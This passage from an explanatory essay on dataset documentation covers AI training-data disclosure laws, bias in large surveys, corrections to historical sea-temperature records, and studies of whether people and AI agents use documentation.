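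- how the data serve the system's purpose
- the number of data points, for which a range will do, and their types
- whether the data include copyrighted material, personal information or aggregate information about consumers
- any cleaning or other processing, and the reason for it
- when the data were collected, and when the developer first used them
- whether the developer used synthetic data

None of the twelve asks about known errors, or about uses for which the data are unsuitable.

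Shen and colleagues recount that the bill originally required "a description" of the data. After opponents objected that its terms were vague and that it did too little to protect trade secrets, legislators weakened the requirement to a high-level summary, allowed ranges for the number of data points and limited the law to generative AI.

The two laws also carry different penalties. The EU can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, 3% is €300 million. AB 2013 sets no penalties itself, but Shen and colleagues expect California to enforce it through the state's Unfair Competition Law, which has a maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation.

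Suppose that naming its sources would raise a developer's risk of losing a $100 million copyright case by one percentage point. The expected cost of naming them is then $1 million. In California, withholding them is cheaper unless the state can count 400 violations. In the EU, a 1% chance of a €300 million fine already gives withholding them an expected cost of €3 million. A court order to publish, or bad publicity, would add to the cost of withholding them in both places.

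According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Providers of older models have until 2027 to comply.

AB 2013 is in force, but xAI is challenging it in court, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak in breach of the First Amendment and is too vague to follow. *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that on 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues, and criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI appealed, and a federal appeals court heard the arguments on 18 November. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according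 to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). Its ruling will decide only whether xAI gets temporary relief, leaving the constitutional questions open.

### What developers have published

The threat of fines seems to have had an effect in Europe. In March 2026, seven months after the duty to publish training data summaries began but before anyone could enforce it, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found none from leading developers such as OpenAI, Google and xAI. By the first week of August, all three had published at least one.

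The August count comes from AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). AIAL is the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit also work. It found 39 summaries and graded 38 of them, mostly C for transparency and between C and D for usefulness. The grades and the figure of 20 missing summaries depend on the lab's reading of the law. OpenAI, for example, had published a summary for its model GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, which would be allowed if the two are similar enough. The omissions that the lab lists are easier to check:

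- No provider named the specific websites it had crawled, although the template asks for them.
- Most providers said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which of its dated versions.
- Some, including Mistral, did not identify their crawlers, so website owners can't tell which ones to block.
- None mentioned the data sources over which copyright owners and others are suing AI developers.
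- Only one Chinese provider, MiniMax, had published a summary that the lab could find.

People who test a model need to know which version of Common Crawl the developer used, not just that they used it. If a set of exam questions appeared online in March 2025 and the developer used only a version from 2024, the model can't have seen them there. If the developer used a version from the summer of 2025, a high score may partly reflect memory.

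California's early disclosures are no more precise. Shen and colleagues report that OpenAI names only broad categories, such as public, partner, user and synthetic data. Google covers all its generative AI services in one brief statement, which says the datasets may include copyrighted material. Shen and colleagues consider Anthropic's disclosure the most detailed, with some information on how the company acquires and processes data. But Model Republic's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* argues that it was written to be "maximally vague" and mostly repeats what everybody in the industry already knew.

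These documents may set the standard for other developers. The law firm Goodwin (2026) says that many smaller developers seem to have been waiting to see what OpenAI and Anthropic would publish.

### Too vague or too revealing

Critics say the required summaries could not achieve the laws' aims even if every developer filled them in honestly. Shen and colleagues compare what people might want to learn from a disclosure with the minimum information they would need to learn it.

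| What somebody wants to know | What they would need |
|---|---|
| Whether the data include any personal information | A statement from the developer |
| Whether the data include their own name or book | A way to search the data |
| Whether the data include the questions of a particular test | A way to search the data |
| Whether the data represent a population fairly | A large random sample, or all the data |

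AB 2013 requires only the first. An illustrator can learn that xAI used "public internet data", which covers nearly every drawing on the web. A developer in Kenya might read that a model's training text includes Swahili. In a collection of a trillion words, that could mean 10 billion words of Swahili (1%) or 10 million (0.001%), and the model would probably be much worse at Swahili with only 10 million.

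xAI objects from the other side that the law already asks for too much. It says that it would have to find and summarise information about every dataset behind every model since 2022, and that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what to collect. It also argues that consumers care how well a model performs and have no use for technical details of its training, so that only competitors would benefit.

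The complaint about effort is the weakest of these. Blankvoort and colleagues reviewed five European summaries. Four passed, including those from Hugging Face and from the Swiss research project Apertus, which got straight A's. If small teams can do this, a company that spends billions on computing can too. But those teams had already decided to be open, so their success doesn't address the complaint about secrets.

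Judge Bernal wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the information to judge a model. A doctor, for instance, might want to know whether a model's training included medical research. Bernal left open the possibility that later evidence would show the summaries to be of little use. In *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the Knight First Amendment Institute supports California on the ground that a few large companies control what the public can learn about these systems.

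The two sets of objections partly undermine each other. The Institute for Law & AI points out that if California accepts disclosures as general as OpenAI's, xAI will find it hard to show that compliance reveals anything valuable. xAI has posted a short summary that it says reveals no trade secrets. But a summary with nothing useful to competitors may also give users very little information. At the November hearing, an appeal judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, and the phrase "high-level summary" doesn't define that limit.

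Some facts would help users far more than rivals. The collection dates, the version of Common Crawl and the share of each language would answer many of users' questions while revealing little about how a company cleans or combines its data. Developers have a stronger case for withholding the full list of sources from the public, but that case does not extend to a regulator bound to confidentiality.

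Even then, somebody has to check that the answers are true. American food labels, which inspired many proposals for AI disclosure, are a discouraging precedent. Shen and colleagues cite a random sample from 1994 in which 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, and the responsible agencies later gave up on random sampling. Laboratories can test food, but nobody can reliably work out from a finished model what its developer left out of the summary, because a model can learn from a text without ever repeating it.

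Cryptography might eventually let a developer prove what data it trained on without making the data public. The developer would publish a checksum of the data before training starts, and later prove to an inspector that it used those data and no others. Shen and colleagues regard this as a subject for research, and warn that such methods depend on exact matches. If a novel is in the data with one comma changed, its checksum will differ, and a search for the original will miss it.

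## Whether missing context can be recovered from the data

If analysts could work out a dataset's context from its values, it would matter much less that the producers had forgotten to record it, lost it in copying or kept it secret. The clinic's five weekly counts fit several explanations, but that is very little data. Optimists think users can often manage without documentation if they have enough data and clever enough analysis.

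### The case for relying on the data

Chris Anderson, then editor in chief of *Wired* magazine, gave the best-known statement of this view in *The End of Theory* (2008). He argued that very large datasets force people to look for patterns first and find a context for them later. "With enough data, the numbers speak for themselves," he wrote. His main example was Google, which ranked web pages by the links leading to them and did not need to know why one page was better than another.

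A year later, the Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira made a narrower argument in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*. They discussed a collection of a trillion words from the web that was full of spelling mistakes and broken sentences and lacked the hand-checked grammatical labels of older collections. They thought its size outweighed these drawbacks. This is reasonable for a program that learns to translate, because people misspell a phrase in many different ways, but the correct version appears often.

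Analysts can also check data against other data. *Data Quality Assessments* (Foorthuis, 2026) describes 15 ways to judge the quality of a dataset, and several need little or no documentation. Software can look for impossible combinations, such as a child with a driving licence, or compare two systems that should agree. An analyst could also compare the clinic with its neighbours. If every clinic in the district has a 0 in week 3 and about double the usual number in week 4, a holiday is a much better explanation than an outbreak.

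Checks can also expose errors in the data that the documentation doesn't mention, or errors in the documentation itself. A comparison with satellite data led researchers to the faulty floats that had made the ocean appear to cool, and the absence of single women in the German Credit dataset was a clue that its published codes were wrong.

All this is a good reason to check data but a weaker reason to do without context, because extra records reduce only the errors that cancel out.

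### Meng's identity

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives a formula for how far the average in a dataset is from the average in the whole population:

error = ρ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ

- The *error* is the average among the people in the dataset minus the average among everybody.
- *f* is the share of the population that the dataset covers.
- σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the quantity, which measures how much people differ from one another. If everybody were the same, one record would be enough.
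- ρ (rho) is the correlation, across the whole population, between the quantity and being in the dataset. It is positive if people with high values are more likely to be recorded, and negative if they are less likely.

In the derivation of the formula, *R* is again 1 for everyone in the dataset and 0 for everyone else, and *Y* is the quantity. The average in the dataset equals the population average of *R* × *Y*, divided by *f*. Subtracting the population average of *Y* leaves the covariance of *R* and *Y*, divided by *f*. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, and the standard deviation of *R* is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Dividing that by *f* gives the formula's middle term. The derivation uses only algebra, so the formula holds for any dataset whose recorded values are correct, whatever the collection method.

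Suppose 1% of the 231 million Americans eligible to vote in 2016 reveal whether they support a candidate, which gives 2.3 million records. Suppose also that half of all voters support the candidate, so σ is 0.5, and that ρ is 0.005. The middle term is √(0.99/0.01), or 9.95, so the error is 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5 = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points.

A random sample of *n* people has a typical error of 0.5/√*n*, which is 2.5 percentage points when *n* is 400. So the 2.3 million records give an estimate about as accurate as 400 random ones would.

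In this example, a correlation of 0.005 means that 1.05% of the candidate's supporters answered and 0.95% of everyone else did, a difference of only one person in a thousand. Meng estimated a correlation of similar size, about −0.005, in a large survey of the 2016 presidential election for support for Donald Trump, whose voters were slightly less likely to report their choice.

The usual margin of error would not reveal this. For 2.3 million random records, it is about 0.06 percentage points, roughly 40 times smaller than the actual error. A larger dataset would have an even smaller margin around a wrong answer, as Meng notes.

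The next table shows how many random records a dataset is worth when its average is the only thing of interest.

| Share of the population in the dataset | If ρ is 0.005 | If ρ is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 400 | 4 |
| 50% | 40,000 | 400 |
| 80% | 160,000 | 1,600 |
| 99% | 4,000,000 | 40,000 |

The optimists are right about the last row, where the dataset covers 99% of the population. *Unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a discussion on a statistics blog, explains that such a dataset will be nearly correct even if its producers collected it badly. A big dataset with lower coverage isn't necessarily almost as safe. Meng began this work after a government agency asked whether to trust a 5% survey or administrative records covering 80% of people. A truly random sample of 5% of American voters would contain 11.6 million people and be far better than the 80% dataset in either column. In practice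 many people don't answer surveys, so the choice depends on how biased each source is.

With random sampling, ρ is zero on average, and its typical size is about 1 divided by the square root of the population. For American voters that is about 0.00007, so even a ρ of 0.005 is about 76 times the typical size. A sample of volunteers would need extraordinary luck to produce a correlation as small as 0.00007. A note that the producers drew the sample at random is therefore very useful, because it gives the user reason to believe that ρ is tiny.

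The dataset can't supply that reason. Everyone in it has an *R* of 1, and nobody can calculate a correlation with something that never varies. If an analyst could estimate ρ from the dataset alone, they could use the formula to calculate the error and subtract it, and could correct any biased dataset this way. The same gap in the data left the infection rate among the 20 untested patients unknown.

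Meng suggests borrowing ρ from similar data, for example by using the errors in 2016 polls to judge 2020 polls. That may well help, but the analyst has to know that the two sets of polls reached people in similar ways, which is a fact about how they were collected.

The identity concerns averages over a population, so it does not refute everything the optimists claimed. Meng left predictions about individuals to a later paper. A company that wants to know which advertisement people will click can test its guesses the next day and discard the bad ones. Anderson wanted science to learn from this approach, but an analyst who estimates how many people are ill often cannot test the estimate in this way.

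### Three surveys of vaccination

Researchers had a rare chance to measure ρ in 2021, because the CDC was counting COVID-19 vaccinations while several surveys asked Americans whether they had been vaccinated. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki et al., 2021) compared three of the surveys with the CDC's count of adults who had received a first dose.

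| Survey | Usual number of answers | Error in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

The smallest survey was the most accurate. Its 95% confidence intervals included the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves, while those of the Facebook survey were far from that figure and too narrow to see on a graph. Bradley and colleagues calculated that in April 2021 the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses were as informative as a random sample of fewer than ten people. A random sample of nine people is typically off by about 17 percentage points, and the Facebook survey was off by about that much a few weeks later.

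By Meng's formula, a ρ of only about 0.01 is enough to produce a 17-point error in a survey of this size. ρ is this small partly because the survey reached only about one in a thousand adults each week. Vaccinated and unvaccinated people may still have differed greatly in how likely they were to respond. For example, if half of all adults had been vaccinated and the survey reported 67%, vaccinated people would have been twice as likely to take part.

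The surveys recruited people in different ways. Delphi-Facebook invited active Facebook users. The Census Bureau texted and emailed the households on its list for which it had a phone number or an email address, about 81% of the total. Ipsos recruited its panel by post and gave tablets and internet access to people who had no internet at home.

Survey researchers usually try to repair such differences by weighting, or counting the answers of underrepresented groups more heavily. The Facebook survey was weighted for age and gender but not for education or race, although people without a degree were underrepresented by nearly 20 points and were less likely to be vaccinated. More weighting would have helped, but probably not enough. The Census Bureau weighted its survey by education and race, and its estimate of vaccination was still more than ten points too high in late May.

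Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one March wave of the Axios-Ipsos survey using only age and gender, as the Facebook survey did. The resulting estimate was 2 percentage points too high, while the Facebook survey's estimate at that time was 11 points too high. Axios-Ipsos was evidently more accurate mainly because of how it recruited respondents, rather than how it weighted their answers.

A biased dataset can still show trends accurately if its error is constant. The Facebook survey's error grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so the survey exaggerated the speed of vaccination as well as the level. It also compared states poorly at first. The correlation between its ranking of states and the CDC's was only 0.31 in March, though it rose to 0.78 by May.

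Smaller surveys can be inaccurate too. Two of three other small or medium-sized surveys that Bradley and colleagues examined also missed the CDC's figure. The CDC's count was imperfect because some vaccinations were reported late, but the two large surveys would still be wrong even if that count were off by 5%.

The Facebook survey's producers had written that it was meant for comparisons and that users should be cautious about its estimates of levels, though they published such estimates themselves. The warning was sensible, but users could not have learned from it that the estimates would be wrong by 17 points or that some comparisons would fail too. Checking the survey against the CDC's count revealed both problems. The survey also asked people whether they were willing to be vaccinated, but there was no official count to check those answers against.

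### Dropped digits in Japanese sea temperatures

Sailors were measuring the temperature of the sea long before anybody studied climate change, usually by hauling up a bucket of water and putting a thermometer in it. According to one standard estimate from these readings, the North Atlantic warmed by 0.82 °C between 1908 and 1941, about twice the global average, while the north-western Pacific cooled by 0.39 °C. Climate models could not reproduce this pattern, and many researchers tried to explain it by natural changes in the oceans.

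*Correcting datasets leads to more homogeneous early-twentieth-century sea surface warming* (Chan, Kent and colleagues, 2019) looked for missing context in the temperature readings themselves. It grouped readings taken with buckets by country and by "deck", the set of punch cards that once stored them. It then paired readings from different groups if the ships had been within 300 km and two days of each other, which gave 6.1 million pairs for the early twentieth century. Two ships that close together should measure almost the same temperature, after adjusting for place, season and hour. If one group's readings are colder than its neighbours' over thousands of pairs, the likely reason is how people took or processed them.

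Japan's Kobe Collection was one of the largest groups of readings in the Pacific. Until 1930 its readings were on average 0.07 °C warmer than others nearby, but from 1935 they were 0.28 °C colder. The early readings had tenths of a degree, in a pattern typical of whole degrees Fahrenheit converted to Celsius. From 1933 nearly all were whole degrees Celsius.

Temperatures in whole degrees may have been rounded or truncated. Rounding is almost harmless because it moves some values down (18.2 becomes 18) and others up (18.9 becomes 19). Truncation drops whatever follows the decimal point, so both values become 18. If the tenths digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, truncation lowers the average by 0.45 °C.

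The researchers did not think of this explanation first, though it looks obvious in hindsight. Chan (2021), in *Combining Statistical, Physical, and Historical Evidence to Improve Historical Sea-Surface Temperature Records*, recalls suspecting that the Japanese navy's new ships had caused the cold readings, because the ships were larger and water cools more on the way up to a higher deck. But a calculation put that effect at less than 0.1 °C, and the readings stayed cold after most of the large ships had sunk.

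Chan then showed a draft to Elizabeth Kent, who had worked with the records for more than 30 years. Kent knew of an online library of documents about how organisations had digitised the records. According to the manual for this deck, US Air Force staff had dropped the decimals when they entered the Japanese readings.

Correcting each group's readings made the warming much more even. The researchers estimated that the correction raised the North Pacific's warming between 1908 and 1941 from 0.31 to 0.55 °C and lowered the North Atlantic's from 0.85 to 0.65 °C. Weather stations on land provided a fairly independent check. Off East Asia, the sea trend changed from −0.06 to 0.34 °C, very close to the 0.33 °C on land. The correction helped less off eastern North America, where it lowered the trend from 0.91 to 0.64 °C, still twice the 0.32 °C on land.

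The correction did not depend on the manual, because the paired readings show how much each group differs from the others, and an analyst can subtract that difference without knowing its cause. Chan and colleagues did this for a German deck whose readings were about 0.33 °C too warm after 1920. Like the Japanese data, the deck contains a growing share of whole degrees, but the surviving documents mention no major change to the data, and the cause is still unknown. The manual was valuable because it confirmed that the Japanese shift came from data processing and not from the sea or the ships.

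A more serious limit is that comparing ships can't reveal an error they all share. If every bucket cooled the water by 0.3 °C, every pair of ships would still agree. Researchers have to estimate shared errors in other ways, such as by calculating how fast water cools in a bucket, and their corrections may still be incomplete. Scimex's *Early 20th century oceans might have been warmer than we thought* describes a later study in which global temperatures estimated from ocean data for 1900–1930 were on average 0.26 °C colder than those estimated from land data. The researchers suspected a remaining bias in the bucket readings.

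Even a different kind of measurement may share the fault. Air temperatures taken on ships at night would normally be a good check on sea temperatures, but the Air Force staff had truncated those too. An analyst who compares the clinic with its neighbours could run into the same problem. If all the clinics use the same software and the network failed in week 3, every clinic will have a 0, as it would after a holiday.

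Accounting for differences between the groups also widened the margin of error on the global warming trend for 1908–1941 from 0.03 to 0.10 °C, because averaging thousands of readings doesn't reduce an error that a whole group shares.

### Unrecorded instruments

Researchers have also used patterns in the recorded values to work out which instrument a crew used. Ships with engines draw in seawater for cooling, and from the 1930s many crews measured the temperature of that water instead of hauling up a bucket. The water comes from 5 to 15 metres down, where the sun has less effect, so its temperature changes little between day and night. The engine's heat also makes the readings slightly too warm.

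Chan found groups of supposed bucket readings with both features, including some from Russian ships in the 1980s and 1990s, which suggests that these groups contain mislabelled engine-room readings. But other causes, such as better-insulated buckets or less time on deck, could produce a similar pattern. Chan favoured mislabelling partly because the pattern and engine-room readings both first appeared in the 1930s, an argument that relies on the history of ships as well as the temperatures.

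The expendable probes that helped to cause the false ocean cooling are a harder case, because the best correction depends on the probe's model, which often wasn't recorded. NOAA's *XBT Bias Depth and Temperature Corrections* lists nine papers with corrections, one of which varies the correction by type of probe. Others rely on comparisons that don't require knowing the model, and two of these compare the probe's calculated depth with the depth of the sea floor. If a probe hits the bottom at a charted depth of 500 metres but the depth formula puts it at 520, the formula overstates the depth by 4%. A workshop in 2008 ended without agreement on the best way to correct the bias.

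An analyst can narrow down an unrecorded probe model from the date, the ship's country and the greatest depth in the record. Common models carried enough wire for about 460, 760 or 1,830 metres, so a probe that sent back temperatures from 700 metres did not have the shortest wire. A record that stops at 450 metres could come from any of these models, because a longer wire may have snapped.

Researchers can test such guesses by hiding the probe model in records that include it and counting how often the method identifies it correctly. But a method that is right for 90% of these labelled records may do worse on the unlabelled ones, because the labelled records may not be a representative sample. Crews that didn't write down the model may have come from different countries or decades and used different probes.

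### What made recovery possible

These successes involved some combination of another source that covered the same events, a trace in the values of the process that produced them, and a surviving record of the data's history or a person who knew it.

| Missing fact | Another source | Trace in the values | Surviving record | What researchers learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation of Japanese sea temperatures | Ships nearby | Whole degrees | Digitisation manual | The size of the error and its cause |
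| Fault in the German deck | Ships nearby | More whole degrees | None that explains it | The size of the error only |
| Model of an old ocean probe | Better instruments, sea-floor charts | Greatest depth | Ship's country and date | A probable model |
| Sex of the 310 German borrowers with code 2 | None known | None reliable | Correct meaning of the code | That the file does not record it |

The first three also involved physical quantities that change gradually. The sea is nearly the same temperature 100 km away, so researchers can check one ship's readings against another's. But they can't infer one borrower's sex from another's, even with a thousand more loans from the same bank.

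Two sources may also disagree, with no way to tell from the data which is right. Foorthuis describes a study that compared cancer patients' records in two medical registries. Neither registry was reliable enough to settle the differences, so staff corrected them by asking at each patient's next visit.

Recovering context can also take much longer than recording it. Chan's work on the sea temperatures took up much of a doctorate, while the Air Force presumably wrote its note about the decimals in a few minutes.

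### Descriptions written by AI models

AI language models can write a description of a dataset in seconds, which may help publishers who lack the time to write one themselves. Whether the description recovers any missing context depends on where the model gets its facts.

Gan, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is More?*, tested how the information given to a model affects the dataset descriptions it writes. They had four small open models describe each of 252 datasets from the London Datastore, a public collection of data about the city. Each model described each dataset three times, first from the title alone, then with the column names added, and finally with a few sample rows as well. Another AI model scored every description from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as clarity, coverage, provenance and limitations.

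| Model | Change after adding column names | Further change after adding sample rows | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.07 | +0.03 | −0.04 |
| Qwen 3 8B | −0.22 | +0.02 | −0.20 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.16 | +0.06 | −0.10 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.14 | +0.12 | −0.02 |

More information made the average score slightly worse for all four models. Given the column names, the models tended to list technical terms instead of explaining what the dataset was about. For a dataset called "Financial Capability and Child Poverty", Llama wrote a readable account of how the data could help poor families when it had only the title. When it also had the column names, it described two tables and used the abbreviation "LSOA", a kind of small statistical area, which few outsiders would know.

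But the readable version included invented data sources and guesses about the variables. The AI judge scored how good a description seemed but could not check whether it was true. Gan and colleagues warn that descriptions written from titles alone can contain plausible details that nobody could know from a title, such as how often the data are updated. Scores may therefore have fallen partly because the descriptions contained fewer invented details, which would be an improvement.

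Their analysis of what the descriptions covered is consistent with this. When Qwen had only the title, 12% of the points it made concerned provenance, but this fell to 2% with column names and 1% with sample rows. For Llama it fell from 15% to 9%. Column names and sample rows would normally include little about provenance, but the title includes even less, so the models devoted the largest share of their points to the data's origins when they had the least evidence. Some of those statements may have been true, since the models could have seen the London Datastore's pages in training, and others may have been too vague to be false. Gan and colleagues did not count how many were wrong.

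They also compared the models' descriptions with the publishers' own. An AI judge chose the model's version for 73% to 93% of datasets, depending on the model. This is weak evidence that the models did better, because an AI judge may favor the long, complete-sounding prose that AI models write. It could choose three fluent paragraphs with an invented source over a publisher's short note that the figures come from a 2011 survey.

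To test how often models invent a dataset's history, researchers would need to take datasets whose history is known, withhold that history, and count how often a model answers correctly, answers wrongly or gives no answer. The test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Croissant fields came closer to this because people checked the model's answers, but the model had the dataset papers to read. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) survey research on preparing data with language models in *Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?* and list hallucinations (plausible false statements) as a problem that persists even in advanced AI agents.

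The four models in Gan and colleagues' study are small, and today's best models would surely write better descriptions. An agent that can search the web and compare datasets could also recover some of the missing context. It might pair millions of ship readings or find the Air Force manual, as Kent did for Chan. But it could not recover a fact that is missing from both the file and every other source.

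For the clinic's table, a model might write that the district health office updates the data weekly and that the 0 marks a public holiday. Both statements are plausible but could be wrong. A user who finds the known-errors field empty may phone the clinic, but one who reads that the 0 marks a holiday probably won't. Publishers could reduce this risk by requiring the model to cite evidence for each statement, such as a document or a pattern in the values, and to leave the field blank if it has none.

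## Whether people and AI agents use the documentation they are given

Datasheets, machine-readable records and disclosure laws all depend on somebody reading what the producer writes and acting on it, which often doesn't happen. Researchers were still using the wrong codes for German Credit in 2026, seven years after the correction. Some users never open the documentation, and others read it without seeing how it affects their own analysis.

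If AI agents use documentation reliably, it will matter less that people don't. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in several steps, for example by reading files and running code, and it can search a thousand-page codebook in seconds.

### Engineers with and without a datasheet

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested datasheets on 23 machine learning engineers, eight of them students. Each had about 25 minutes to plan how to use a set of photographs for an invented chain of jewellery shops, which wanted software that could detect faces on its security cameras and later recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. Boyd deliberately chose unbalanced photographs, of which 71% appeared to show men and 89% white people. A model trained on them might well misidentify women and people who aren't white more often.

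Eleven of the engineers, chosen at random, also received a datasheet. It recorded that the photographs came from a website whose users were mostly white and male, and that the people in them had not necessarily agreed to publication. The engineers thought aloud as they worked. Boyd then interviewed them, starting with general questions about their plans and ending by asking whether they had noticed any ethical or legal issues.

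| When the engineer first mentioned an ethical problem | With a datasheet | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| While working | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
| In answer to the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

Ten of the 11 engineers given a datasheet read at least part of it, though nobody had told them to. Three remarked on its length and closed it, but came back when they had questions about the data. The engineer who never read it was the only one of the 23 participants who named no ethical problem.

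The conditions encouraged the engineers to read the documentation, because they had only two other things to look at and knew that a researcher was recording their screens. The sessions also took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when engineers in both groups may have been unusually alert to race and policing.

Seven out of 11 is a much higher share than four out of 12, but the groups are so small that the gap could easily be due to chance. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.22. If datasheets made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear in about 22% of such experiments.

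Noticing a problem also doesn't necessarily lead to a different conclusion. Engineers who agreed that the photographs were unbalanced disagreed about what to do. Some wanted the mix of people to match the shops' customers, others wanted equal numbers from each group, and one planned to darken the skin in existing photographs. Four engineers suggested replacing the photographs, and all four had a datasheet. That split would be unlikely by chance (p is about 0.04), but it is one of many comparisons that Boyd could have made, and an engineer without a datasheet considered the more drastic step of stopping the project. Because the task had no correct answer, the experiment can't show whether datasheets prevent mistakes.

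All 12 engineers without a datasheet named a problem once the interview began. A well-timed question may therefore work about as well as a document for problems that anyone can see in the photographs. But engineers can't get facts from a question if those facts aren't in the data, such as whether the people in the photographs had agreed to publication.

### Analysts who had read about the noise in Wikipedia data

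A later study looked at what people do with documentation after reading it. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, publishes daily view counts for each page, broken down by country. To protect readers' privacy, it releases two altered versions of these counts. One rounds every count up to the next 100. The other adds random noise that is equally likely to raise or lower a count and stays within about 36 views for 95% of counts.

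In *Having Confidence in My Confidence Intervals*, Triedman, Sarathy and colleagues (2025) wrote documentation for both versions, revised it with advice from five experts, and gave it to 15 people with experience in data science. They asked each person to read it before starting work.

The first task was to find the most viewed page on a certain day and give a 95% confidence interval for its true number of views. The documentation contained the answer almost word for word, and 14 of the 15 people got it right. The second task was to give a 95% confidence interval for the page's average views over ten days. Only three people reasoned correctly about it, and two of them had recently taken or taught a statistics course.

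| Method | Possible error for one day | Possible error for a ten-day average |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | About 36 either way | About 11 either way |
| Rounding up | Up to 100 too high | Up to 100 too high |

Averaging partly cancels random errors, so over ten days the interval shrinks by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Rounding up always raises the value, so nothing cancels. Several participants thought the errors would instead accumulate over the ten days, and one compared them to interest on savings.

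This mistake makes people too cautious about the random noise. Suppose a page averages 1,000 views a day over ten days in one country and 1,030 in another. The noise in the difference between those averages is only about 16 views either way, so the gap of 30 is probably real. An analyst who thought each average could be off by 36 or more would dismiss the gap.

These were capable analysts who had just read a clear description of the noise. They could repeat a fact from the documentation but mostly could not work out what it meant for a new calculation. The study had no comparison group without documentation, so it can't show how much the documents helped, and 15 people are too few to estimate how common the mistake is among analysts.

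Experience with the data seems to matter too. One participant, who reviews research papers, said that not accounting for redirects (page titles that forward the reader to another page) can change Wikipedia figures by up to 25%, and that they reject papers for this "all the time".

### AI agents and the manuals of American surveys

In *LongDA*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents can find what they need in long documentation. They took 505 questions from official reports on 17 American government surveys, then gave agents the survey data and manuals but not the reports. The documentation averaged 263,000 tokens, or roughly 200,000 English words. An answer counted as correct if it was within 5% of the published figure or differed from it by no more than 1.

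One question asks what share of American adults are obese. The agent has to find the column with each person's body mass index, the column with their age and the official definition of an adult, which here means 20 or over. It also has to choose a weight, which is the number of people in the population that each participant stands for. The share is then

100 × Σ(*w* × *y*) / Σ*w*

where *w* is a participant's weight, and *y* is 1 if the participant is obese and 0 if not.

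This survey has two sets of weights, because staff interview people at home and then examine only some of them in a mobile clinic. A hypothetical population of 100,000 younger and 100,000 older adults illustrates why the choice of weights matters.

| Group | Interviewed | Examined | Obese | Interview weight | Examination weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 100 | 80 | 24 | 1,000 | 1,250 |
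| Older | 100 | 50 | 25 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

With the examination weights, the 130 people examined represent the whole population and the obesity rate is 40%. With the interview weights, older people count for too little because so many of them skipped the examination, and the rate is 37.7%. Both figures look reasonable, but the benchmark would mark 37.7% wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5 searched the manuals, found both weights and chose the examination weights.

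GPT-5 answered 69% of all questions correctly, while other models ranged from 12% to 53%. The agents also had to submit each answer in the required form, such as one number or a list in a set order, and many failed to.

| Model | Answers in the required form | Correct | In the required form but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 69% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 67% | 53% | 14% |
| GPT-5-mini | 70% | 41% | 29% |
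| GLM-4.7 | 27% | 19% | 8% |

So the gap between GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 comes entirely from unfinished work. When DeepSeek gave a usable answer, it was right 79% of the time, compared with 76% for GPT-5, although DeepSeek may have finished mainly the easier questions. The last column is the most worrying for users, because a wrong percentage is less obvious than a missing answer.

The agents used the documentation. Li and colleagues had told them to consult it and not to rely on what they already knew, and GPT-5 ran 1,704 keyword searches over 30 groups of questions. Its score fell from 69% to 58% when it lost keyword search but could still read the manuals in other ways. Letting the models reason for longer did not help. The researchers conclude that the agents mainly struggled to find the right passages. This is plausible, but they scored only final answers and did not count how many errors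 came from misreading a manual.

These models all date from 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best agents can do now. The test also left out some of the harder parts of survey work, such as calculating margins of error.

### Wrong answers that look normal

Tests with newer models better show which problems remain. In *Fail Loudly* (September 2026), Yan, Deng and colleagues ran several agents on 1,054 data analysis tasks from three existing benchmarks. One agent, DS-STAR, repeatedly checks its own plans and results. Running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it scored zero on 580 tasks, and on 405 of those (70%) it gave a normal-looking wrong answer without reporting any difficulty. These errors were silent, like those of the X-ray models that seemed to recognise COVID-19.

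In one task, the agent had to place two top-five rankings side by side. It joined them without specifying how to match the rows, so the software paired every row of one with every row of the other and produced a tidy table of 25 rows. In another case, joining two tables dropped a year of data without triggering an error message.

The largest group of silent errors involved the wrong scope, such as the wrong file, period or set of rows. Documentation should help most with these, because the data seldom show which period or group a question is about.

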